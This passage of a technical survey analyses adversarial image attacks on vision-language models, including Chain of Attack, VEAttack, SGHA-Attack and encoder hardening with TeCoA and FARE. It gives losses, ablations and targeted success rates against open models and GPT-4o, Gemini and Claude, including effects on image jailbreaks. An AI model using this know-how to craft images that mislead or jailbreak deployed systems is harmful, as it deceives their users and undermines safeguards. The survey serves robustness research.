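The correction also leaves most of the picture's unwanted details in place. At a cosine of −0.204, the average at the end of the search, the correction removes a part about 20% as long as the picture's gradient, and what remains has 98% of the original length. A dog's breed or background mostly doesn't affect the match to "a photo of a dog", so its effect on the gradient remains.

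### Chain of Attack

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, had already combined the two kinds of target by averaging their embeddings. Let *e*(*x*+*δ*) be the embedding of the altered image, *e<sub>I</sub>* that of the target picture and *e<sub>T</sub>* that of the target sentence, all of length 1. With one surrogate, averaging the targets amounts to the same thing as adding up the two similarities:

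$$e(x+\delta)\cdot\left(\alpha\, e_I + (1-\alpha)\, e_T\right) = \alpha\, e(x+\delta)\cdot e_I + (1-\alpha)\, e(x+\delta)\cdot e_T$$

At each step, Chain of Attack uses a separate model to caption the altered image, averages the caption's embedding with the image's, and compares the average with the target. A contrastive term also pushes the average away from the clean photograph and its caption.

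The captions show how the image's apparent content changes during the search, for example from a bird in a park to boys playing baseball. The attack can't compute from a caption which pixels to change, because no gradient passes through a string of words. The caption affects the gradient only because Xie and colleagues rescale the averaged embedding to length 1.

Their ablation used UniDiffuser as the victim, one CLIP surrogate and a budget of 8/255. The image target alone succeeded on 90.0% of images. Averaging in the text raised this to 90.6%, the step-by-step captions to 91.7% and the contrastive term to 94.2%. The averaging contributed the least, though the high starting rate left little room for improvement.

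The best balance between the image and text targets also varied a lot. The best weight for the image target was 0.1 for the captioning model ViECap, 0.7 for SmallCap, 0.3 for UniDiffuser and 0.5 for LLaVA 7B. The main results match those at the best weight for each of these victims. An attacker could only find that weight by testing images on the victim, so the results overstate what transfer alone can do.

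The next table gives targeted success rates from this study and from a rerun by Wang and colleagues, both at 8/255 with 100 steps. Wang and colleagues used the judging method that Xie and colleagues introduced.

| Study | Victim | Text target | Image target | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| | SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 56.8% |
| | UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
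| | LLaVA 7B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| | LLaVA 13B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| | BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| | InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 72.0% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| | LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% | 42.4% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1% | 15.6% | 10.6% |

In the rerun, Chain of Attack did worse than the plain image target on five of the six victim models, possibly because its weight didn't suit them. Either way, combining targets doesn't reliably help, and the ten-point gain that Huang and colleagues got from a weighted sum on GPT-4o needs a larger test.

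### Contrast with other pictures and sentences

A contrastive loss rewards the image for being closer to the target than to something else. *VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the image with many pictures of the target and many of the original subject, using only the few directions in which the embeddings vary most. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 94.2% of images across seven open VLMs and on 95.6% against GPT-4o.

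Without the contrasting pictures, the average on the open models fell to 86.2%. Choosing them at random gave 93.7%, nearly as much as choosing the ones most similar to the altered image. Using five pictures on each side instead of 50 still gave 89.4%. M-Attack reached 71.9% in the same test, but VCP-Attack used eight surrogates, and its rate dropped to 87.6% with four. The criterion was also generous, because a language model only had to decide whether a caption was closer to the target or the original subject, with the options given in both orders. A caption could therefore pass without describing the target well.

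Contrast may be more important for text targets. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single CLIP surrogate and only text to make one perturbation that should turn any photograph into a chosen class, in most tests a hen. Their loss compares the target's name with the names of all the other classes. It also replaces embeddings with differences between embeddings:

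$$\cos\left(e(x+\delta) - e(x),\; g(c_{\text{target}}) - g(c_{\text{source}})\right)$$

Here *g* is the text encoder. One sentence names the target, and the other names what the clean photograph shows. Xu and colleagues introduced the differences to cancel peculiarities of the training photographs, such as a blue tint. The differences should also eliminate the incentive to cross the modality gap, because both sentence embeddings lie on the same side of it and subtracting one from the other removes the gap.

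The earlier two-coordinate example shows the effect. Its first coordinate is content, and its second separates images from texts. The clean image was at (0, −0.4), image A at (0.8, −0.4) and image B, which had crossed the gap, at (0.5, 0.4). Suppose the source sentence is at (0, 0.4) and the target sentence at (1, 0.4), so their difference is (1, 0). Image A has changed by (0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with that difference. Image B has changed by (0.5, 0.8), which has a cosine of only 0.53.

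Comparing the target with other sentences should help for a similar reason. An image that only moves towards the region where texts lie gets closer to all sentences, so it gets hardly any closer to the target relative to the others.

Xu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and measured how many ImageNet photographs various classifiers labelled "hen". They used a perturbation budget of 32/255.

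| Version | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Without differences | 66.8% | 45.1% | 70.7% | 48.7% |
| Without other class names | 20.4% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| Without random changes to the image | 2.4% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

The modality gap probably explains little of the drop in the third row, since the differences alone should already have cancelled it. A thousand-class classifier includes many birds, and the other class names presumably help to separate a hen from a partridge. Random changes to the image were as essential here as for the logit loss.

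### Whether the text target is weak in itself

Text targets can transfer to closed models even from one surrogate. At 16/255, the perturbation made by Xu and colleagues succeeded on 80 of 100 photographs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64 with GPT-4 and 54 with GPT-4o. These counts include answers that named both the hen and the original subject. GPT-4o named only the hen in 16 cases. In another 24, it recognised the hen as an unnatural layer over the photograph, and these did not count as successes. A year earlier, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) had optimised individual images towards sentences on several CLIP models and misled GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Advanced. One was an image of a turtle altered to pass as a cannon. The search used random noise, shifts and several resolutions.

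Text targets can therefore transfer well, and using only one surrogate doesn't fully explain why they transferred so poorly in 2023. AttackVLM compared the whole image with one sentence in the same way at every step. Later attacks varied the image, added surrogates or compared the sentence with others. Each change makes it harder to satisfy the loss with a pattern that only one encoder matches to the target. In tests by Huang and colleagues, AttackVLM with one surrogate reached at most 6% on GPT-4o, while the text target with three surrogates and random crops reached 74%. That difference is much larger than the eight points between the text and image targets.

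The text target still seems to be at a disadvantage when the search is simple. In the table of Chain of Attack results, the image target did better on ten of the eleven victim models. The exception was LLaVA 7B, where both targets nearly always failed. The image target's lead was under one point on LLaVA 13B but clear on the other nine.

The results from Wang and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with *InstructTA*, where the text and image targets did equally well once the surrogate and victim shared an encoder. Wang and colleagues don't state which surrogate they used for each victim, but they mention surrogates of the same sizes as the victims' encoders, so some pairs may have shared one too. The image target still did better every time. Running the text target from the GPT-4o experiment on each of the experiment's three surrogates separately, with the random crops unchanged, would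 show how much of the improvement came from the ensemble.

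## Class token or patch tokens in the vision encoder

AttackVLM and most of its successors match CLIP's final embedding, which comes from the class token, but LLaVA's language model takes the patch tokens as input. *VEAttack*, by Mei and colleagues, therefore computes its loss on the patch tokens. With CLIP as the surrogate, the attack made the captions of VLMs that use the same encoder nearly useless, but it barely affected two of the three VLMs tested with other encoders. It transferred much better to those models when the surrogate was a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks.

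### A loss on the patch tokens

If *z*(*x*) stands for the patch tokens of an image, the attacker maximises

$$L = -\cos\left(z(x+\delta),\, z(x)\right)$$

Because this loss uses only the vision encoder, the same altered image can serve for captioning and for any question.

Mei and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for it. The first is that a change in the patch tokens can't vanish in the projector. If the projector is a single matrix *W*, then

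$$\lVert \Delta z\, W \rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \lVert \Delta z \rVert$$

where *σ*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They measured about 0.6 in LLaVA 1.5 7B, so a change of length 10 would keep a length of at least 6. The bound doesn't strictly apply to that model, whose projector has more than one layer, and a change that reaches the language model need not alter the answer.

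The second argument is that an attack on the class token moves the patches only a little. Suppose the class token gives equal attention to itself and all *n* patches in the encoder's last layer. When the attack works backwards from the class token, most of the change goes to the class token's own input, and each patch gets only about 1/(*n*+1) of it. In the forward direction, each patch then combines three small changes: its own, a share of the class token's, and the average of the other patches'. Each patch moves by about 3/(*n*+1) of the class token's movement, and together the patches move by

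$$\frac{\lVert \Delta z_{\text{patches}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta z_{\text{class}} \rVert} \lesssim \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 256 patches, the ratio is 0.19. The 3 is based on the assumption that the layer's value matrix doesn't stretch vectors. Mei and colleagues measured a stretch of 1.23, which raises the 3 to about 4 and the ratio to 0.25.

The proof calculates the effect for one layer and assumes that the change keeps its size through earlier layers. This leaves out the important fact that the class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so an attacker who can alter only pixels has to change it through the patches. The argument makes it plausible that a class-token attack wastes effort, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

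### The ablation

Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA 1.5 7B with a budget of 4/255, using the cosine loss on different tokens. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

| Tokens in the loss | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
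| Class token | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Attacking the class token alone caused most of the damage to captions, so its indirect effect on the patches is substantial. Attacking the patches directly worked better on all three tests, and adding the class token to the loss only diverted the optimization from them.

The advantage depends on how the attacker measures the change, though. The patch attack left a captioning score of 39.6 when it used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. A squared distance on the class token left 25.2 in another of the paper's tests, so the class token was the better choice with this kind of loss. This may be because a few patch tokens with long vectors can dominate a Euclidean distance, while cosine similarity computed token by token ignores length.

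MiniGPT-4 may be another exception. In a comparison at 8/255, its captioning score was 5.4 after the class-token attack and 10.0 after the patch attack, although the paper's text gives 13.7 for the patch attack.

The theory doesn't explain why attacking the patch tokens lowered CLIP's classification accuracy more than attacking the class token. CLIP uses only the class token to classify a picture, so an attack on that token should be more effective. Over twelve classification datasets, with a budget of 4/255, the patch attack lowered average accuracy from 58.8% to 7.3%, while an attack using squared distance on the class token lowered it to 12.3%. The two attacks used different distance measures, which may account for the difference. An output loss on the class scores lowered accuracy the most, to 1.3%.

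### Damage to models that share the encoder

The main results for VEAttack are grey-box averages over three victims, OpenFlamingo 9B and two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, which all use the surrogate's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. The budget was again 4/255. VT-Attack, from *Break the Visual Perception*, also disturbs the patch tokens, along with the relations between them. It ran for 1,000 steps instead of 100.

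| Test | No attack | Class-token attack | VT-Attack | VEAttack | Drop with VEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 104.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA | 33.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 | 66.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

The paper's abstract reports 94.5% for captioning and 75.7% for question answering. The second figure comes from TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. On VQAv2, a more general set of questions, the drop was only 45.2%, and VT-Attack caused a larger one.

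Mei and colleagues suggest that attacks harm question answering less than captioning because the language model relies more on the instruction when answering questions. In one comparison, the average attention from the answer's tokens to the instruction was 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions. A model can also guess many VQAv2 answers without seeing the picture, which keeps its accuracy from falling as far as a captioning score can.

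Including the language model in the loss hardly helped. Adding its hidden states changed captioning scores at 4/255 from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, and the attack took almost four times as long. An attacker who has the victim's encoder and wants to spoil captions therefore loses little by ignoring the rest of the model. However, the best attack through the full model did more damage, reducing LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 10.1% for VEAttack.

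### Victims with other encoders

The results are very different when the victim has another encoder. Mei and colleagues quadrupled the budget to 16/255 and tested the images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 against three more VLMs. MiniGPT-4's captioning score fell by 43%, from 96.7 to 55.2. mPLUG-Owl2's fell by 6% and Qwen-VL's by 5%, even though Qwen-VL's encoder is a larger CLIP model.

The larger encoders weren't better surrogates. Images made on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder reduced that model's score to 9.1 but left LLaVA's at 114.5, almost exactly its normal level. Images made on Qwen-VL's encoder didn't transfer either.

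Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure on eight VLMs in *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models*, an earlier version of *Grounding-Driven Attack*. They used 1,000 photographs, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. They gave GPT-4.1 the clean photograph and asked whether the victim's caption could still describe it. The encoder attacks used CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, and the output attack used the whole BLIP-2 model.

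| Victim | Vision encoder | Output attack | Embedding attack from the Bard study | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 84.4% (surrogate) | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 26.8% | 25.0% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 23.0% | 24.2% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 23.2% | 23.0% | 28.2% |
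| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 8.4% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | undisclosed | 5.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

On the last five victims, the output attack and the Bard study's embedding attack were within two points of each other. An embedding loss had a clear advantage only where the victim shared its surrogate's encoder. The comparison is limited because each attack used a single, different surrogate and no random changes to the image, but it suggests that the shared encoder, rather than the loss, may explain that advantage.

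Some of these successes may also be ordinary captioning mistakes, which can't be ruled out because the paper gives no success rate for unaltered photographs. Even the weakest attack it tested on captions was counted as successful on 17.6% of images with LLaVA and 19.0% with Qwen2.5-VL.

LLaVA's 46% is surprisingly low for a model with the surrogate's encoder. Mei and colleagues found that VT-Attack reduced LLaVA's score on the same dataset by 84% with half the budget. The measures differ, since a judge can accept a plausible caption that shares little wording with the human ones. CLIP ViT-L/14 also comes in versions for two image sizes, so the surrogate and LLaVA's encoder may have been similar but not identical. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute LLaVA's resistance, compared with OpenFlamingo, to its stronger language model. That may be right, but the two systems also feed the image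 to the language model in different ways.

### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to two causes. One is that models attend to different parts of an image. In their attention maps of one image, two CLIP encoders and LLaVA all emphasise different regions. The overlap figures in the later version of the paper are better evidence than this single example. They also mapped where VT-Attack changed the patch tokens most. In a photograph of a person, the largest changes were in the background instead of the face.

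The other proposed cause is redundancy. Several patches carry the same meaning, so an attack has to disturb nearly all of them. When Zhang and colleagues masked most of a dog, LLaVA still recognised it from what remained. A person could probably do the same, so the redundancy may be in the photograph as much as in the model. Redundancy also fits the experiment by Neo and colleagues, in which LLaVA usually stopped mentioning an object after losing all the tokens at and around it. But redundancy can't be much of an obstacle by itself, because it is also present in grey-box tests, where VEAttack ruined captions with a budget of 4/255. It probably matters when a perturbation has less effect on an encoder it wasn't optimised for and leaves some patches almost intact.

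The proposed remedy, Semantic-Guided Multimodal Attack (SGMA), was later renamed the Grounding-Driven Attack. It uses an uneven pixel budget to address the first cause and puts extra pressure on noun-phrase patches to address the second. The ablation adds one part at a time.

| Version | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens pushed away from their clean values | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
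| Embedding also pushed away from the caption | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Extra pressure on noun-phrase patches | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Perturbation concentrated on important regions | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| VT-Attack, for comparison | 46.0% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

The full SGMA attack beats VT-Attack by 8 to 10 points. Most of this lead comes from the last step, which lets important pixels exceed the nominal budget. Before that step, with the same limit for every pixel, SGMA was 2.8 points ahead on LLaVA, 3.8 ahead on InternVL3 and slightly behind on Qwen2.5-VL. Giving VT-Attack the same uneven budget would show whether SGMA's loss contributes much. For the full attack on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the paper's results table lists 16.6% and 13.2%, but its text gives 25.2% and 18.2%.

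The first row uses a loss close to VEAttack's, but with the class token included. Its rates are almost the same as those of the Bard study's embedding attack (38.4%, 25.0% and 24.2%). If that attack used only the final embedding here, spreading the loss over all the tokens did not help against these victim models.

Changing the surrogate had a larger effect than any of these parts. Against LLaVA, the full attack succeeded on 55.4% of images with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, which was trained without text.

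### Replacing only the encoder

If attacks on VLMs work through the encoder, a more stable encoder should protect the whole system. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robust CLIP* by replacing the encoder in LLaVA 1.5 and OpenFlamingo without changing the projector or language model.

They compared two ways of hardening CLIP. Both are forms of adversarial training, in which every training step first looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget and then adjusts the encoder to reduce the damage. They differ in the loss. With *f* as the image encoder and *g* as the text encoder, the two losses are

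$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\delta}\; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(c_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(c_k))}}$$

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\delta}\; \lVert f(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues, trains the encoder against an output attack. It uses labelled ImageNet pictures and trains the encoder so that the altered picture still matches the name of its class, *c<sub>y</sub>*, better than the other class names. FARE trains against an embedding attack. It needs no labels and keeps the altered picture's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean picture.

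Schlarmann and colleagues expected TeCoA to distort CLIP's embeddings of content that the ImageNet class names don't cover. TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, which doesn't constrain the length of the embedding. This matters for a VLM because its projector was trained on the original CLIP embeddings. FARE trains the new encoder to keep its embeddings close to those of the original. Fine-tuning with either method took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

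The table shows results for LLaVA 1.5 7B with encoders hardened at 4/255, before and after an untargeted attack of the same size through the full model.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 37.1 → 0.0 | 74.5 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 → 35.3 | 20.7 → 9.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 → 40.9 | 27.6 → 10.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 |

FARE preserves normal performance better than TeCoA and is about as robust or slightly more so. With either defense, the attack still removes more than half of the captioning score.

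Targeted attacks were much less successful against hardened encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six exact sentences, using 25 pictures for each sentence and 10,000 steps per picture. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, they succeeded on all 150 pictures when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder, and on none when it used either of the encoders hardened against changes of that size.

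A picture reaches LLaVA's language model only through the encoder, so an encoder whose output never changed would block every attack. These encoders' outputs still change, which makes the targeted result more informative. It suggests that minimizing the output loss requires large changes in the encoder's output, even though the loss doesn't measure them. Tiny changes in the tokens could in principle be enough if the language model amplified them, but if that were an easy route, the attack should have found it at least occasionally in 10,000 steps.

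Replacing the victim's vision encoder with FARE also stopped transferred images from doing visible damage to LLaVA or OpenFlamingo. With the original encoders, images that Schlarmann and colleagues optimised through the whole of OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3.

In the first half of that result, adversarial images made with an output loss transferred between two VLMs with the same encoder and different language models, when the goal was only to spoil a caption. The image jailbreaks in the forty-model study failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder. The difference in goal therefore seems to explain at least part of the jailbreaks' failure.

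Hardening the encoder reduced jailbreaks made directly on LLaVA. With image perturbations of up to 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 requests using the original CLIP encoder and 15 using the hardened encoder, FARE, compared with 12 or 13 without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

### Hardened encoders as surrogates

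Mei and colleagues used the same hardened encoders to craft the adversarial images and in the models they attacked. The table shows COCO captioning scores. The first three victims are LLaVA 1.5 7B with different encoders, attacked with a budget of 8/255. The other three were attacked with a budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | LLaVA, CLIP | LLaVA, TeCoA | LLaVA, FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
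|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made on hardened encoders lowered the performance of every victim model, while those made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the hardened victims. Using FARE, a hardened encoder, as the surrogate instead of CLIP increased the drop from 43% to 91% on MiniGPT-4, from 6% to 33% on mPLUG-Owl2 and from 5% to 27% on Qwen-VL.

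All three surrogates used the same loss, layer and architecture and differed only in the encoder's weights, so the comparison is unusually clean evidence that an ordinary encoder's peculiarities limit transfer. A hardened encoder barely responds to faint patterns that would fool ordinary CLIP, so the search has to find changes that alter the picture's content for other encoders as well. Mei and colleagues tracked the patch tokens during the attack and found, as this explanation predicts, that images made on FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, while images made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

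Using a hardened surrogate can replace some of the elaborate techniques for improving transfer. In a test on matching pictures with captions, VEAttack's success rate against ALBEF, another image-text model, rose from 16.6% to 35.4% when the surrogate was changed from ordinary CLIP to FARE, a hardened version. DRA, an attack designed for transfer, reached 27.8% with ordinary CLIP. However, DRA was more successful than VEAttack against a convolutional version of CLIP, at 64.9% compared with 55.2%.

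Images made on TeCoA reduced LLaVA with FARE to 25.1, while images made on FARE itself reduced it only to 48.6. The same happened with OpenFlamingo (22.6 against 36.4). An attack with full access to an encoder should do at least as well as one transferred from another encoder, so the direct attack on FARE did not find the worst perturbations, and its score overstates FARE's robustness.

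## Aligning middle layers and the projector

A loss on patch tokens, like one on the class token, is computed at the end of the vision encoder. Two targeted attacks also compute a loss elsewhere. SGHA-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, matches the target at several earlier layers of the encoder as well as at the end. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA), which matches the target in the projector.

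Both attacks beat earlier ones that used only the final embedding. But in the tests on open models, IPGA's surrogate used the victim's own vision encoder, and SGHA-Attack's probably did too, so those results are largely grey-box.

### The four losses of SGHA-Attack

The attacker starts with a target sentence *c*. An image generator draws a pool of pictures from it, and the attacker keeps the five whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the sentence's. These reference images are *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>5</sub>. With *f* as the surrogate's image encoder and *g* as its text encoder, the first two losses are

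$$L_{\text{txt}} = 1 - \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, g(c)\right), \qquad L_{\text{ref}} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \cos\left(f(x+\delta),\, f(r_k)\right)$$

The first is AttackVLM's text target. The second is an image target with five pictures instead of one. Suppose two references have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The first coordinate is the content they share, and the second is a detail on which they differ, such as the background. An image that copies the first reference has similarities of 1 and 0.28 to the two references, an average of 0.64. An image with embedding (1, 0), which has the shared content and neither background, averages 0.8. Using several references therefore reduces the reward for copying one picture's accidental details, which Huang and colleagues saw as the weakness of a single image target.

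The weights *w<sub>k</sub>* favour the references that best match the sentence:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(r_k), g(c))/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(f(r_j), g(c))/\tau\right)}$$

Wang and colleagues set *τ* to 5. Under the printed formula, this makes the weights almost equal, so the attack is close to using a plain average. For example, if two references have similarities of 0.35 and 0.30 to the sentence, the first gets only 1% more weight than the second.

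The third loss applies the same references inside the encoder. At each chosen layer ℓ, it compares the class token of the altered image with the weighted average of the references' class tokens, and does the same for the patch tokens after averaging them over the picture:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \sum_{\ell} \left( \lambda_{\text{cls}}\, D(u_\ell, \hat{u}_\ell) + \lambda_{\text{patch}}\, D(\bar{v}_\ell, \hat{\bar{v}}_\ell) \right)$$

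*D* is 1 minus the cosine similarity, *u* is the class token, *v̄* is the average patch token, and the hats mark the references' values. Averaging the patch tokens means the target's objects don't have to appear in the same places as in the references. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the attack uses layers 7, 9 and 11 of 12.

The fourth loss compares the image with the sentence at the same depths:

$$L_{\text{mid}} = \sum_{\ell} D\left(u_\ell W,\; t_\ell P\right)$$

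Here *t*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the text encoder's summary token at layer ℓ. *W* and *P* are the matrices CLIP uses to map its final image and text vectors into one space. CLIP's training never applied them to earlier layers, so a high similarity there doesn't necessarily mean a shared meaning. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the four losses.

### What the ablation says about depth

Wang and colleagues started from the text target and added the other losses in different combinations. They ran each attack for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255 and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer matched the target. The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 images.

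| Losses | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text target at the final embedding | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| + references at the final embedding | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| + references at the middle layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| + text at the middle layers | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| + references at both | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| All four losses | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Moving the references from the final embedding to the middle layers gained 27 points on LLaVA (from 66.1% to 92.9%), 9 on BLIP-2 and 2 on UniDiffuser. The larger jump on LLaVA, from 27.6% to 92.9%, overstates the value of the middle layers because that version also added image targets.

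Much of the second row's gain comes from having any image target. In the same study, AttackVLM's image target, with one picture and no text, succeeded on 61.0% of images with LLaVA and 82.8% with BLIP-2, almost as many as five references plus the sentence. Extra references helped more on UniDiffuser, where the single picture succeeded on 72.1% of images. Even there, most of the improvement in the CLIP score came from using one selected reference, which raised it from 0.697 to 0.742. The complete attack with five references reached 0.771.

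Two things besides depth changed between the second and third rows. The middle-layer loss includes patch tokens, which the final embedding does not, and it has more weight. With the published settings for ViT-B/32, the weights of the middle-layer terms total 7.65, compared with 1 for the references at the final embedding, so the text target matters less in the third row. The weight probably explains little of the gain on LLaVA, since the image target without any text reached only 61.0%. The patch tokens could explain more, but the ablation doesn't include a version without them.

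The differences between victims also suggest that middle-layer references may help because the loss is measured near the victim's input, not because middle layers are especially general. LLaVA uses patch tokens from near the end of the encoder, while UniDiffuser uses CLIP's final embedding. For a 24-layer encoder like LLaVA's, the attack uses layers 14, 18 and 22, and layer 22 is very close to where LLaVA takes its tokens. Middle-layer references helped most where the final embedding is a poor stand-in for what the language model receives. On UniDiffuser, references at the final embedding gave a higher CLIP score than middle-layer references, 0.755 against 0.739.

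The fourth row is a cleaner test of depth because it uses only class tokens and the same sentence as the first row. Success rose by 35 points on LLaVA, 30 on UniDiffuser and 13 on BLIP-2, so matching a text at several depths works better than matching it only at the end. But the middle-layer text loss adds almost nothing once the attack has image references. It changed the success rate on LLaVA from 66.1% to 65.3% when the references were at the final embedding, and by 0.2 points when they were at both depths. Image references and middle-layer text seem to correct the same weakness in the text target.

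Wang and colleagues chose the layers by testing combinations on UniDiffuser, then checked the pattern on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Three layers did better than one, and layers spread over the upper half of the encoder did better than the deepest consecutive ones. This broadly agrees with attacks on classifiers, which also favor middle layers, although layers 7, 9 and 11 of 12 are rather late. Unlike ILA's rule, this method requires testing attacks on victim models.

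### Which surrogates match their victims

Wang and colleagues don't say which surrogate they used for each victim, but their layer settings match the three encoder sizes among the open victims. They also call the UniDiffuser test the ViT-B case. If each surrogate was the victim's own encoder, the pairs would be as follows.

| Victim | Vision encoder | Image target | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
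| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 82.8% | 94.7% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 84.0% | 95.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.0% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input | 15.6% | 73.4% |

The results suggest that most of these pairs did share an encoder. In this rerun of AttackVLM, the image target raised BLIP-2's CLIP score from 0.448 to 0.758, a gain of 0.31. The gain was 0.09 in the original study and about 0.26 in *InstructTA*, which used BLIP-2's own encoder. In the rerun, the text target raised the score almost as much, to 0.751, although GPT-4 accepted fewer of the resulting answers.

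A second clue comes from M-Attack, whose random crops help keep the search from overfitting to a single encoder. This should hurt the attack when the victim uses that same encoder. On BLIP-2, M-Attack succeeded on 9.9% of images, compared with 82.8% for the plain image target. M-Attack did better than the plain image target against closed models, whose encoders are unknown.

For those closed models, Wang and colleagues used three CLIP surrogates and 100 image-target pairs. They combined their own losses with M-Attack's crops at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

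| Budget and steps | Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 100 steps | Image target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | M-Attack | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| | SGHA-Attack | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 16/255, 300 steps | Image target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | M-Attack | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| | SGHA-Attack | 79% | 67% | 26% |

At the larger budget, SGHA-Attack leads M-Attack by 19 to 32 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This is the study's best evidence for transfer to unfamiliar encoders. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aligning middle layers, because the new losses also added four more references and a text target. The ablation covers only open victims, so the middle layers' share of the gain on GPT-4o is unknown. The plain image target's complete failure also shows that a high success rate on open victims poorly predicts success on closed ones.

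### The Q-Former

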